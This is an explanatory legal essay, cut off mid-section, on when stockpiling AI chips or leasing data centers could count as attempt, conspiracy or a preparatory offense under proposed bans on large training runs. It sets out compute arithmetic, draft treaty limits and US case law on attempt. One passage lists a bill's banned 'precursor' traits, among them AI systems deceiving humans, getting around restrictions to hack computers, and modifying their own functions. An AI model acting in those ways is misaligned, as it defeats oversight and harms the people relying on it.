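# Attempt, Conspiracy and Preparatory Offenses for Stockpiling AI Chips

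## The banned training run and the steps that lead to it

Inchoate offenses, mainly attempt and conspiracy, are crimes of taking steps toward another crime, which lawyers call the target offense. A man who lies in wait with a loaded gun can go to prison even if nobody has been harmed, and so can two people who agree to rob a bank and rent a getaway car. For a few dangers, especially terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, legislatures have added offenses that apply at even earlier stages.

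Some recent proposals for governing artificial intelligence would create a new target offense of training an AI model that is too large or too capable. If one became law, a government would probably want to act before the model existed, because someone can copy a finished model's files in hours. It would look to the earlier purchases and contracts, most of which are ordinary commerce. Legal scholars have written almost nothing on when buying processors or leasing a data center could itself be an attempt, a conspiracy or a preparatory offense. Anyone studying the question has to adapt doctrine that courts and legislatures developed for other matters, such as bombs and robberies.

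### What a training run needs

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters, often many billions of them. To train it, engineers feed it enormous amounts of text or other data and let a program adjust each parameter, over and over, so that the model's predictions improve. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. One such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of them measures the size of a training run. For language models, engineers use a simple estimate:

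total FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more operations. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can calculate this before the run begins from two figures in a planning document, so a developer will usually know in advance whether a run would cross a legal limit.

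Ordinary processors are far too slow for runs of this size, so developers use accelerators, or AI chips, which are built for this arithmetic. The best-known is Nvidia's H100, which can perform up to about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Companies also use these chips to run finished models for customers (inference), and scientists use them for simulations unrelated to AI models, so the purpose of the chips can't be determined from the hardware alone.

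Training on one accelerator would take far too long, so developers connect hundreds or thousands into a cluster. The chips must exchange results constantly, so they need a very fast network, as well as a building with enough power and cooling. A thousand H100s with their servers draw more than a megawatt.

Cloud companies rent out accelerators by the hour or under long contracts, so a developer need not own any of this hardware. This matters legally because the person who trains the model may never possess a chip, while the company that possesses the chips may know little about what its customer is doing with them.

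The remaining requirement is the training pipeline, meaning the data and the software. Engineers collect text, filter it and convert it into tokens. They also need code that spreads the model across the cluster, saves copies of it during the run and restarts the run when a chip fails. Much of that code is free to download, and developers reuse it for different models.

### What a ban might forbid

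The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers regard superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has published a detailed proposal for a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need no permission for smaller runs. By the formula above, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model with a billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

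The ceiling is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and anyone can already download either. People could keep using existing models, since the ban covers new training. The limit is so low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and setting it too high could do immense damage. Scher and colleagues also leave room to change the thresholds, and note that better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same computing. A moving threshold is awkward for criminal law, because chips that a company bought for a lawful run could look like preparation for a crime after the limit drops.

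A separate rule in the draft concerns hardware alone and would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers and would take years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the cap leaves a wide margin. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the monitored chips and would check whether their operators were running existing models or training new ones. To find undeclared chips, governments would track supply chains, require owners to report, watch power consumption and listen to whistleblowers. Treaties like this one bind states, so each government would normally still need its own criminal statute to prosecute a buyer.

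In the United States, the nearest thing to such a statute is a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, defined as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, would have to pause immediately until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems. The 10^25 threshold is ten times the one Scher and colleagues set, so a repeat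 of DeepSeek-R1's training would violate their treaty but, on size alone, fall outside the pause.

The bill contains another ban, which may be its widest. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, which the drafters define as traits that could lead to superintelligence. These include automating or greatly accelerating AI research and getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

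The prohibited training run could be defined by its size or by the kind of system it yields, and the choice affects how hard it is to prove preparation. A prosecutor can prove the intended size of a run from a budget or a configuration file. Proving that someone was preparing to build a system with a given trait is harder, because developers often cannot tell before training ends which abilities the model will have. The precursor ban might also cover existing systems. The sponsors said in September that current models can already hack into computers and automate research, and Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading laboratories have today. On that reading, those laboratories would already be in violation, so there would be no preparatory stage left to punish.

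The word "fund" is the part of the clause most relevant to chips. In Reason's paraphrase, the clause bars a person from funding a system that displays a trait. It probably doesn't cover someone who pays for accelerators before any such system exists, although a prosecutor could argue that the money funds the system the chips will later be used to produce.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short official summary, Sanders and Casar propose penalties for any individual or company that "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bill's bans or its pause. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. The mention of attempts matters because American federal law has no general crime of attempt, so an attempt is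 punishable only where a particular statute makes it so. "Circumvent" could also cover other conduct, perhaps a developer's splitting of one large run into several smaller ones.

This wording comes from a summary, however, and the bill's wording may differ. The summary predates the introduced text and differs from press accounts of it on at least one point. It covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance, while Roll Call describes systems that exceed it. Press reports on the introduced text refer to violations and violators, which leaves unclear whether a separate attempt clause survived. The reporting on the mental element is clearer. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness roughly means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A developer who saw a real chance that a model would show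 a listed trait, and trained it anyway, could be guilty without having wanted that result.

The bill is not law and will probably not become law in its present form. Its sponsors announced it as "forthcoming legislation" on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. They introduced it on September 23, and it is now S. 5493. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described its passage as unlikely in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. In November, Casar was already talking about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would target only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI.

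No law now in force appears to make a training run a crime because of its size or what a general-purpose model might be able to do. Legislators have instead used compute thresholds to impose duties on developers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, which its developer must then assess and reduce. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Both laws rely on fines, as does the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an earlier US Senate bill that went to committee in September 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, summarizes the bill as carrying a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. At that minimum, a forbidden run of 100 days would cost $100 million, which a company with billions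 to spend on computing might treat as a business expense more easily than it could a prison term.

### Six stages on the way to a run

A new developer that set out to train a forbidden model from nothing would pass through roughly six stages.

1. Raising money and planning. The founders write a budget, approach investors and settle on a rough size for the model. Nothing exists yet except documents and conversations.
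2. Acquiring chips. They buy accelerators or sign a contract to rent them. For a large run this may be the biggest expense, and it leaves invoices and shipping records.
3. Leasing or building a data center. They secure a site with power, cooling and a fast network. If they rent from a cloud company, stages 2 and 3 collapse into one contract.
4. Assembling data and training code. Engineers gather and filter the training text and adapt the software to the cluster. Apart from its scale, the work is much the same for a lawful model.
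5. Small test runs. The engineers train miniature versions to find good settings and to predict how the full-sized model will behave. Under the thresholds of Scher and colleagues, a test above 10^22 FLOP would already need approval, so an unapproved one would be a violation in its own right.
6. Launching the full run. Someone starts the program on the whole cluster, and it works for weeks or months.

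An established AI company has already finished stages 1 to 4 for lawful reasons and carries out stage 5 every week, so only a decision separates it from stage 6.

Stage 6 does not always complete the crime either. If the offense is training with more than 10^24 FLOP, a run planned for 10^25 FLOP becomes unlawful only after its first tenth, and until then the developer has at most attempted the offense. Drafters could avoid this by making it a crime to begin a run that the developer intends to take past the limit. If the law bans capabilities instead, the offense is complete even later, when the system first shows the forbidden capability.

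### Why the law usually waits

Two other kinds of offense can apply earlier than attempt and conspiracy. A preparatory offense is a separate statutory crime that punishes preparation too early to count as an attempt. A possession offense punishes holding a thing, and may or may not require proof of what the holder meant to do with it. If a country made it a crime to exceed Scher and colleagues' 16-chip cap, that would be the stricter kind of possession offense, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the owner kept more chips than the cap allows in an unmonitored building, but not what the owner planned to do with them.

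Legislatures reserve such offenses for special dangers, and courts applying the ordinary law of attempt commonly require much more than planning. In much of the United States they look for a substantial step, meaning conduct that goes well toward the crime and strongly confirms the intent to commit it. One reason is that early acts fit many purposes. Someone who buys a thousand accelerators may want to run chatbots or resell the chips at a profit, so to convict at that point, a jury would have to rely almost entirely on what it believed the buyer was thinking. People also abandon plans, and the law has an interest in letting them, but a buyer who is already guilty at stage 2 has less to gain by stopping at stage 5. Finally, punishing such early acts would give police and prosecutors the power to choose whom to pursue among a great many people doing the same outwardly innocent thing.

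This reasoning applies to chips, which nearly always have a lawful use. But it depends on the police being able to wait, because suspects usually become easier to recognize as they get closer to the crime. Someone preparing a banned training run tends to become harder to recognize. The early stages take months or years and leave purchase orders, leases and grid connections, while the last step is a command typed into machines that were already running, and the data center may look no different from outside afterward.

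## What a stock of chips shows about its owner's plans

Investigators can work out from the purchase orders and leases of the early stages how large a training run an owner could carry out and how long it would take. Those documents are much weaker evidence of whether the owner intends to do it. Attempt and conspiracy both require intent, so a prosecutor who has proved only capacity still has most of the case to prove.

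### How long a stock of chips would take

The time a run needs follows from the size of the threshold and the speed of the hardware:

time = threshold FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a competent team. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilization it delivers about 4 × 10^14. Sixteen of them deliver 6.4 × 10^15 and take about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP. The same arithmetic gives the other times in this table.

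| H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 chips unmonitored, because a training run past their main limit would be infeasibly slow on so few. But their draft treaty also bans further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in about six months. They could pass the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks. Even a stock small enough to go unmonitored could therefore be used for some violations of the treaty.

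The formula gives the most that a stock could do, because it assumes that the owner has installed and connected every chip and is using them all for a single run. A thousand chips in crates can't train anything, and a thousand scattered among 50 offices would train a model more slowly, if at all. For this reason Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they share a building, if the links between servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on the same job. The network may be better evidence of the owner's plans than the chip count, since a large training run needs fast links across the whole cluster and many other uses do not. But it is still weak evidence, because a cloud company will install the same network to attract customers who train lawful models.

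A statute would also have to specify how to measure chips' computing power, because the same warehouse could be over a legal cap by one measure and under it by another. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and other chips have different ratios. Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed. The research group Epoch AI compares chips by 8-bit speed if they support 8-bit numbers, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

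### Who owns chips, and what for

Nobody seems to have published a full count of the organizations that own large clusters. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimate that the large public dataset they assembled for *GPU Clusters* covers only 10–20% of the world's cluster capacity as of March 2025.

Estimates of total computing power are better. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle then owned 71% of the world's total. That leaves nearly 6 million in other hands, enough for almost 6,000 clusters of 1,000. The real number must be lower because some owners keep many more than 1,000 at one site. xAI alone had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at two sites in Memphis. But there could still be hundreds of such clusters or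 more.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Investigators who began by looking for whoever possesses the chips would therefore first find companies such as Microsoft or Amazon.

People use AI chips for more than training large language models. Epoch AI's best guess is that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's working capacity at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller AI companies, firms that run freely downloadable models, and work on images, biology and robotics. It also went to the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements, which took perhaps half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025.

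Even at a leading laboratory, full-scale training runs take up a minority of the computing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving its products, and that most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Epoch also estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025. If it could put them all on one run at 40% utilization, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in under half an hour. An owner of that size would have this capacity whatever it intended, so the capacity is no evidence of a plan.

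A smaller owner could have any of several lawful reasons for holding 1,000 H100s:

- It runs existing models for customers.
- It rents the chips out by the hour.
- It does scientific work, such as simulating proteins or forecasting weather.
- It trains models that the law permits. Under the draft treaty, an approved run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would keep 1,000 H100s busy for two weeks.
- It trades in chips and plans to resell them.
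- It is buying ahead, because it expects a shortage or tighter export rules.

The last reason is the most awkward for a prosecutor, because a buyer acting on it behaves much like one stockpiling for a crime. It buys more chips than it can use, perhaps in a hurry, and leaves the surplus idle. Yet this can be sensible business when chips are scarce. A November 2026 overview listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes demand for AI chips as still exceeding supply, and rental prices had risen about 30% earlier in the year. Idle chips are also common. If companies take about three months to install what they buy, as Epoch AI assumes in its main scenario, roughly 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running.

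An owner's purpose for its chips can also change after it buys them. xAI used its Colossus 1 data center to develop its own models, but in 2026 it agreed to rent the entire site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. An honest statement in 2024 of what those chips were for would have been wrong two years later.

Some of the largest future owners will be public bodies or their partners. The European Union plans "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, according to interface, a think tank. Each could perform more than 10^26 FLOP in about a month, and training frontier models is one of their stated purposes.

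### Why a lower threshold catches more innocent owners

Solved for the number of chips, the formula gives the smallest stock that could finish a forbidden training run within a year. That is about 8,000 H100s at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, 800 at 10^25 and 80 at 10^24. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use, about $31,000 a chip, those stocks would cost roughly $250 million, $25 million and $2.5 million. Few organizations can spend $250 million on chips, and a government could probably list most of them from public information. But a university, a hospital group or an investment fund might spend $2.5 million without anyone outside the field noticing.

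David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in November that a proposed 10^25-FLOP safety cutoff could raise costs for smaller developers and so favor the rich laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If the same cutoff also determined whose chip purchases could look like preparation for a crime, small owners would have much more to worry about than the cost of regulation.

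Another problem is that developers can now build very capable models below a high threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A ban on runs above 10^26 would have missed these models. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms and considers training compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

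In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on tracking compute. A reply in the thread points out that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26. That seems right, but it only delays the problem. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of the computing needed for a given capability falling about threefold each year. If that continued for two years, 9 H100s could do what now takes 80. They propose restrictions on algorithm research partly to stop this trend.

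The draft treaty also lets its chief administrator change the thresholds immediately, for 30 days, when delay would pose a security risk. Lowering a threshold would immediately add lawful owners to the group that investigators have to search.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 2,000 organizations own enough chips for a prohibited run, and that 2 of them plan one. Investigators look for a warning sign, perhaps the use of a shell company to buy the chips, that appears in 90% of guilty owners and 5% of innocent ones. About 100 innocent owners would show the sign, compared with 1.8 guilty ones on average, so an owner who shows it is guilty only about 2% of the time.

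Additional signs of a criminal plan quickly strengthen the evidence if they are independent, meaning that an innocent owner who shows one sign is no more likely than other innocent owners to show another.

| Signs present | Guilty owners (average) | Innocent owners (average) | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None required | 2 | 1,998 | 0.1% |
| One | 1.8 | 99.9 | about 2% |
| Two | 1.62 | 5.0 | about 24% |
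| Three | 1.46 | 0.25 | about 85% |

The odds of guilt start at 1 to 999, and each sign multiplies them by 18 (90% divided by 5%). Three signs multiply them by 5,832.

Real signs are rarely independent, because one innocent fact can produce several of them. For example, an investment fund that trains trading models and wants to hide this from its rivals might buy chips through a shell company, refuse to tell the supplier what they are for and put them in an unmarked building. An investigator might count three warning signs, although all three come from the fund's secrecy. If half of the innocent owners who show the first sign also show the second, and half of those show the third, while the rates for guilty owners stay as before, the probability of guilt is about 3% after two signs. After three signs it is between 5% and 6%, compared with 85% when the signs were treated as independent.

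Guilty owners may also learn the signs and avoid them. A careful owner might set up a cloud business with real customers and use part of its capacity for the forbidden run.

The size of the starting group also matters. If a lower threshold raised the number of owners to 20,000 and still only 2 had a prohibited plan, an owner who showed three independent signs would have about a 37% chance of having such a plan. The lower threshold might also create new offenders, but probably not in proportion to the added owners, since most of those would be ordinary businesses with small clusters.

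The best evidence is something that innocent owners almost never have, such as a signed plan for a training run above the limit. If 90% of guilty owners and only 1 in 10,000 innocent ones had such a document, finding it would by itself raise the probability of guilt to about 90%. Even a single configuration file could be stronger evidence than many odd purchases.

### What American law lets a jury infer

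About three quarters of the AI supercomputer capacity that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers is in the United States, so American rules of proof would matter a great deal under any ban. The certainty they require depends on the stage of the case. Police need probable cause to arrest someone and for most searches of private premises. The Supreme Court has refused to define that standard as a percentage. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), it upheld a passenger's arrest after police found cocaine hidden in a car with three men in it, none of whom admitted owning the drug. An owner with two independent warning signs, and so a 24% probability of guilt, might plausibly face a search. A conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and a jury that convicted when the probability of guilt was 85% would be wrong about one time in seven.

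Jurors may ordinarily infer what a defendant knew or wanted from the circumstances, including what the defendant had and how much of it. Cases are harder when a legislature tells jurors that one particular fact is enough to support the inference.

In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Timothy Leary, whom officers had arrested with marijuana at the Texas border. A federal statute let a jury infer from possession alone that the defendant knew the drug had been illegally imported, unless the defendant explained the possession to the jury's satisfaction. The Court held that such an inference is unconstitutional unless there is substantial assurance that the inferred fact is more likely than not to follow from the proved one. After reviewing the available evidence on the marijuana trade, the justices accepted that most marijuana in the country came from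 abroad, but they were not satisfied that most people who possessed it knew this.

How much a stock of chips reveals about its owner's plans depends largely on how many owners of similar stocks plan a forbidden run. On any realistic figures, most people who own 1,000 accelerators don't plan one, so a statute that let juries infer a criminal plan from the size of a stock alone would probably fail.

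The next year, in *Turner v. United States*, the Court held that a jury could infer that James Turner knew his heroin was smuggled, because practically all heroin in the country was. It rejected the same inference for his cocaine, because companies lawfully produced a good deal of cocaine in the United States and thieves stole some of it. Quantity mattered to another charge, under a tax law on distributing drugs. Turner had 275 small bags of heroin, which made it reasonable to conclude that he was distributing it, but he might have kept the cocaine, less than 15 grams of a weak mixture, for personal use.

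Possessing AI chips is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a large lawful supply exists. The quantity is also less informative than it is in drug cases, where someone with far more than a user needs is probably a dealer. Lawful demand for accelerators has no such ceiling, and the best-known companies hold the biggest stocks. A mismatch between the quantity and the owner's explanation can be revealing. If a company says that it runs a chatbot for 200 dentists but has 5,000 H100s on one fast network, a jury could reasonably disbelieve it. Even then, the company might have a lawful reason for holding the chips, such as a plan to resell them.

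*County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979) gives prosecutors more leeway. Police in New York stopped a car carrying three men and a 16-year-old girl and saw two large handguns in the girl's open handbag. State law treated a gun in a car as presumptive evidence that everyone in the car possessed it. The Court upheld the men's convictions because the judge had told jurors they could draw this inference but did not have to, and because the inference made sense on the facts. Courts assess an optional inference against all the evidence at trial, but if jurors must draw the inference, courts examine the rule in general. The prosecution can't rely on a mandatory inference alone unless the proved fact is enough to establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

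A prosecutor could show a jury the size of a chip stock as one piece of evidence of the owner's purpose, alongside others such as a training plan, messages between the founders or lies to an inspector. The size would also help prove that the owner knew what the chips could do, which is easier to prove than purpose. Someone who runs 1,000 H100s can hardly claim not to know that the chips could train a large model.

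If owners had to register their chips, an unregistered stock would be stronger evidence of guilt. In the invented example, suppose that 95% of the innocent owners registered their chips and the 2 guilty ones did not. About 100 innocent owners would remain unregistered, and one further warning sign would raise the probability of guilt to about 26%. An unregistered stock would be more like Turner's heroin, because it would have fewer lawful explanations. There would still be some, for example that the owner didn't know about the rule, distrusted the government or wanted to avoid tax.

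Scher and colleagues deliberately go further. Under their definitions, unauthorized development that exceeds the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence." The clause covers training, so holding chips would not trigger it, and it governs how states treat each other's conduct. If Congress copied it into a criminal statute, an American court would probably ask, as in *Leary*, whether most people who exceed the limit really have that aim. A hospital that used more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model on patient records would be in breach even if it had no wish to build a superintelligence. Congress could avoid this problem by leaving the aim out of the offense and punishing anyone who knowingly exceeds the limit.

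## How far preparation must go to be an attempt

Suppose investigators find a signed plan for a training run above the legal limit, and nobody doubts the company means to carry it out. The company may still not be guilty of attempt, which requires both criminal intent and conduct that goes beyond preparation. Judges have disagreed since at least the 1850s about how far beyond preparation the conduct must go. Under one test, this company could be guilty soon after it installs its chips, while under another it would not be guilty until it started the run.

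### A federal ban would have to mention attempt

In England, Parliament could ban a training run without mentioning attempt, because the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* already makes it a crime to attempt almost any offense that can go before a jury. The United States has no general federal attempt statute. A rule of procedure lets a jury convict someone of attempting the offense charged only "if the attempt is an offense", as the Second Circuit noted in *United States v. Jackson* (1977), a bank robbery case. The bank robbery statute makes attempt an offense, and a section of the drug laws does the same for a group of drug offenses. If Congress banned runs above 10^24 FLOP without mentioning attempt, a developer whom the FBI stopped at 9 × 10^23 would not be guilty of attempt. Prosecutors could still charge conspiracy if two or more people had agreed on the run, because there is a general federal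 conspiracy statute.

Federal law also has no general definition of attempt. When the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, interpreted the word in the drug statute in *United States v. Mandujano* (1974), it found no record of what Congress had meant and built a test from earlier decisions. Judges would probably apply the same test to a training ban that simply added "or attempts to".

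How far preparation must go also depends heavily on the offense being attempted. In *United States v. Sabir* (2011), a terrorism case, the Second Circuit decided what counted as a substantial step by looking at the particular crime the defendant was attempting. If a country made it a crime to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents in an unmonitored building, someone who kept 16 there and tried to buy a seventeenth could be attempting that offense, however far they were from training anything. Federal judges have held that a person who actively negotiates to buy drugs has taken a substantial step toward possessing them, according to *Attempts*, a chapter of model jury instructions from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. A legislature that wanted attempt to apply at the purchasing stage could probably do that more easily by banning possession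 than by broadening what counts as attempted training.

### Tests that look at what remains

On the strictest view, a person commits an attempt only after doing the last act that the crime requires of them. The case usually cited for this view is *R v Eagleton*, an 1855 English decision about a baker who had a contract to supply bread to the poor and delivered underweight loaves. The local authority had credited him in its accounts but had not yet paid. The judges held that he had attempted to obtain the money by fraud, because he had nothing more to do.

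The last-act test is nearly useless for preventing a shooting, since the last act is pulling the trigger. It is more useful against a training run, which can continue for weeks after someone starts it. A thousand H100s would need about 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the police could make an arrest for attempt at any point in that time. They would have less time against developers with more hardware, and only about seven hours if the developer had 100,000 H100s. A defendant might argue that the launch wasn't the last act, because engineers would have had to restart the run whenever a chip failed. That argument would be weak if the software restarted the run automatically.

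American judges had moved away from the last-act test by the time of *Commonwealth v. Peaslee* (1901). Lincoln Peaslee, a carriage painter in Massachusetts with money troubles, had prepared a room of his insured building to burn. It held a pan of turpentine, packing material soaked in turpentine, and a candle on a shelf about six feet away. He offered an employee $50 to put the candle in the pan and light it, but the man refused. That evening the two drove toward the building, but Peaslee changed his mind a quarter of a mile away.

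Oliver Wendell Holmes, then chief justice of the state's highest court, wrote that preparation is ordinarily not an attempt, because a person who still has steps left to take may change their mind. But some preparations come near enough to the crime to count as attempts, and he called the difference "a question of degree." The court set the conviction aside only because the indictment had not mentioned the offer to the employee, and Holmes had no doubt that a jury could have convicted on a proper indictment.

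Holmes wrote in *Peaslee* that collecting materials for a fire would be too remote to be an attempt if the owner had no present intent to light it. An arsonist who planned to light the fire himself had to intend to act without much delay, and to have that intent at a time and place where he could carry it out. Somebody who buys AI chips for a training run planned for next year clearly does not meet this test. The requirement of place matters much less for training than for arson, however, because an engineer with the right password can start a run from anywhere. Once the cluster works, a court applying *Peaslee* would mainly have to decide how soon the run was going to start.

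Holmes added that how close an act must come to the crime may depend on how much that crime is feared. A prosecutor could argue from this that preparing to train a superintelligence becomes an attempt much earlier than preparing to burn down a workshop does. But if judges multiplied the harm of human extinction by its probability, even asking a supplier for a price list might count as an attempt. Courts are unlikely to accept that, because it would abolish the distinction between preparation and attempt for the crimes with the heaviest sentences. They might more plausibly use the seriousness of the crime to settle a close case, such as a training run that engineers have scheduled for the following week.

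The same approach led the New York Court of Appeals to reverse Charles Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery in *People v. Rizzo* (1927). Rizzo and three other men, two of the four armed, drove around the Bronx looking for a clerk they expected to be carrying a payroll of about $1,200. Police followed them and arrested all four. The court had no doubt that they intended a robbery, but it held that an attempt had to come so near to success that the crime would in all reasonable probability have happened if nobody had interfered. The men had not found the clerk, and apparently nobody had drawn the money from the bank. New York courts were still quoting this test in *People v. Naradzay* (2008).

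A developer who has raised the money but is still waiting for chips is in much the same position as Rizzo, since the supplier may never deliver. A developer with a working cluster, finished code and a full set of training data has a weaker defense under *Rizzo*, because it needs only to start the run, whereas the robbers depended on a stranger turning up. The prosecutor would still have to show that the developer would probably have started the run, and soon, and the defense could point out that companies often postpone or cancel large runs.

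### The substantial step

In 1973, an undercover officer in a San Antonio bar gave Roy Mandujano $650 for an ounce of heroin, and Mandujano went out to find a supplier. He came back about an hour later without the heroin and returned the money. The Fifth Circuit upheld his conviction for attempting to distribute heroin. Under the court's test, the defendant must have had the state of mind the crime requires and taken a substantial step toward committing it. That step must go beyond remote preparation and strongly corroborate that the intent was firm.

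This is close to the definition in the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many states have copied in part. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed it in 1962. Its drafters considered and rejected the proximity tests and several others. One would have acquitted anyone who did not yet control some indispensable element of the crime, as Mandujano did not control any heroin. Another required that the defendant's acts reveal the criminal purpose by themselves. A buyer of chips would almost always escape conviction under that test, since the purchase looks the same whatever the buyer intends.

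The drafters wanted courts to focus on what the defendant had already done rather than on what was left to do. A person could be guilty even if major steps remained, so the drafters expected more convictions. Their test would let the police intervene sooner, but they also meant it to spare people who had taken only remote preparatory steps the heavy penalties for attempt.

Under *Jackson*, preparation can become an attempt much earlier than under *Rizzo*. On June 14, 1976, Robert Jackson and others drove to a Brooklyn bank with sawed-off shotguns, handcuffs and materials for masks. They looked inside, decided there were too many customers and put the robbery off for a week. On June 21, Jackson and two others came back and circled the bank until they noticed FBI agents watching, and the agents arrested them. The trial judge thought the question of attempt was close but convicted them of a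 separate attempt for each day. The Second Circuit upheld the convictions, reasoning that either scouting the bank or possessing the equipment could be a substantial step on its own if it strongly corroborated their criminal purpose.

Mandujano could have completed his crime that same afternoon, and Jackson could have walked into the bank, but a developer with a warehouse of chips may be months away from training. The substantial-step test does not rule out an attempt that early, but few of the well-known convictions involve defendants so far from completing the crime. A company that took advance payment from a customer for a forbidden model would have done something like what Mandujano did, but a court might well consider the payment too early to count as an attempt if the company still had to buy all its hardware.

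A disagreement about evidence could also decide a chip case. On one reading, prosecutors may first prove the intent from diaries and messages, and the conduct then only has to support that proof. On a stricter reading, the conduct has to look criminal on its own. The Sixth Circuit has used language that supports both readings. In cases where the supposed drugs were fake, it has required acts that are "unique rather than so commonplace" that law-abiding people also do them. Yet it has also said that the step need only corroborate the intent, not prove it. In 2020 it upheld the conviction of Alebbini, who had bought plane tickets to Turkey, collected his boarding passes and walked toward airport security. The trial judge had found that he was on his way to join ISIS. Catching a plane is about as commonplace as leasing servers, so ordinary conduct can evidently be enough when other evidence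 makes its purpose clear. But Alebbini was much further along in his plan than a buyer of chips would be.

### When possessing materials can be enough

Section 5.01(2) of the Model Penal Code lists seven kinds of conduct that a judge may not reject as legally insufficient for an attempt if they strongly corroborate the criminal purpose, though the jury can still acquit. Two of the seven concern materials for use in the crime.

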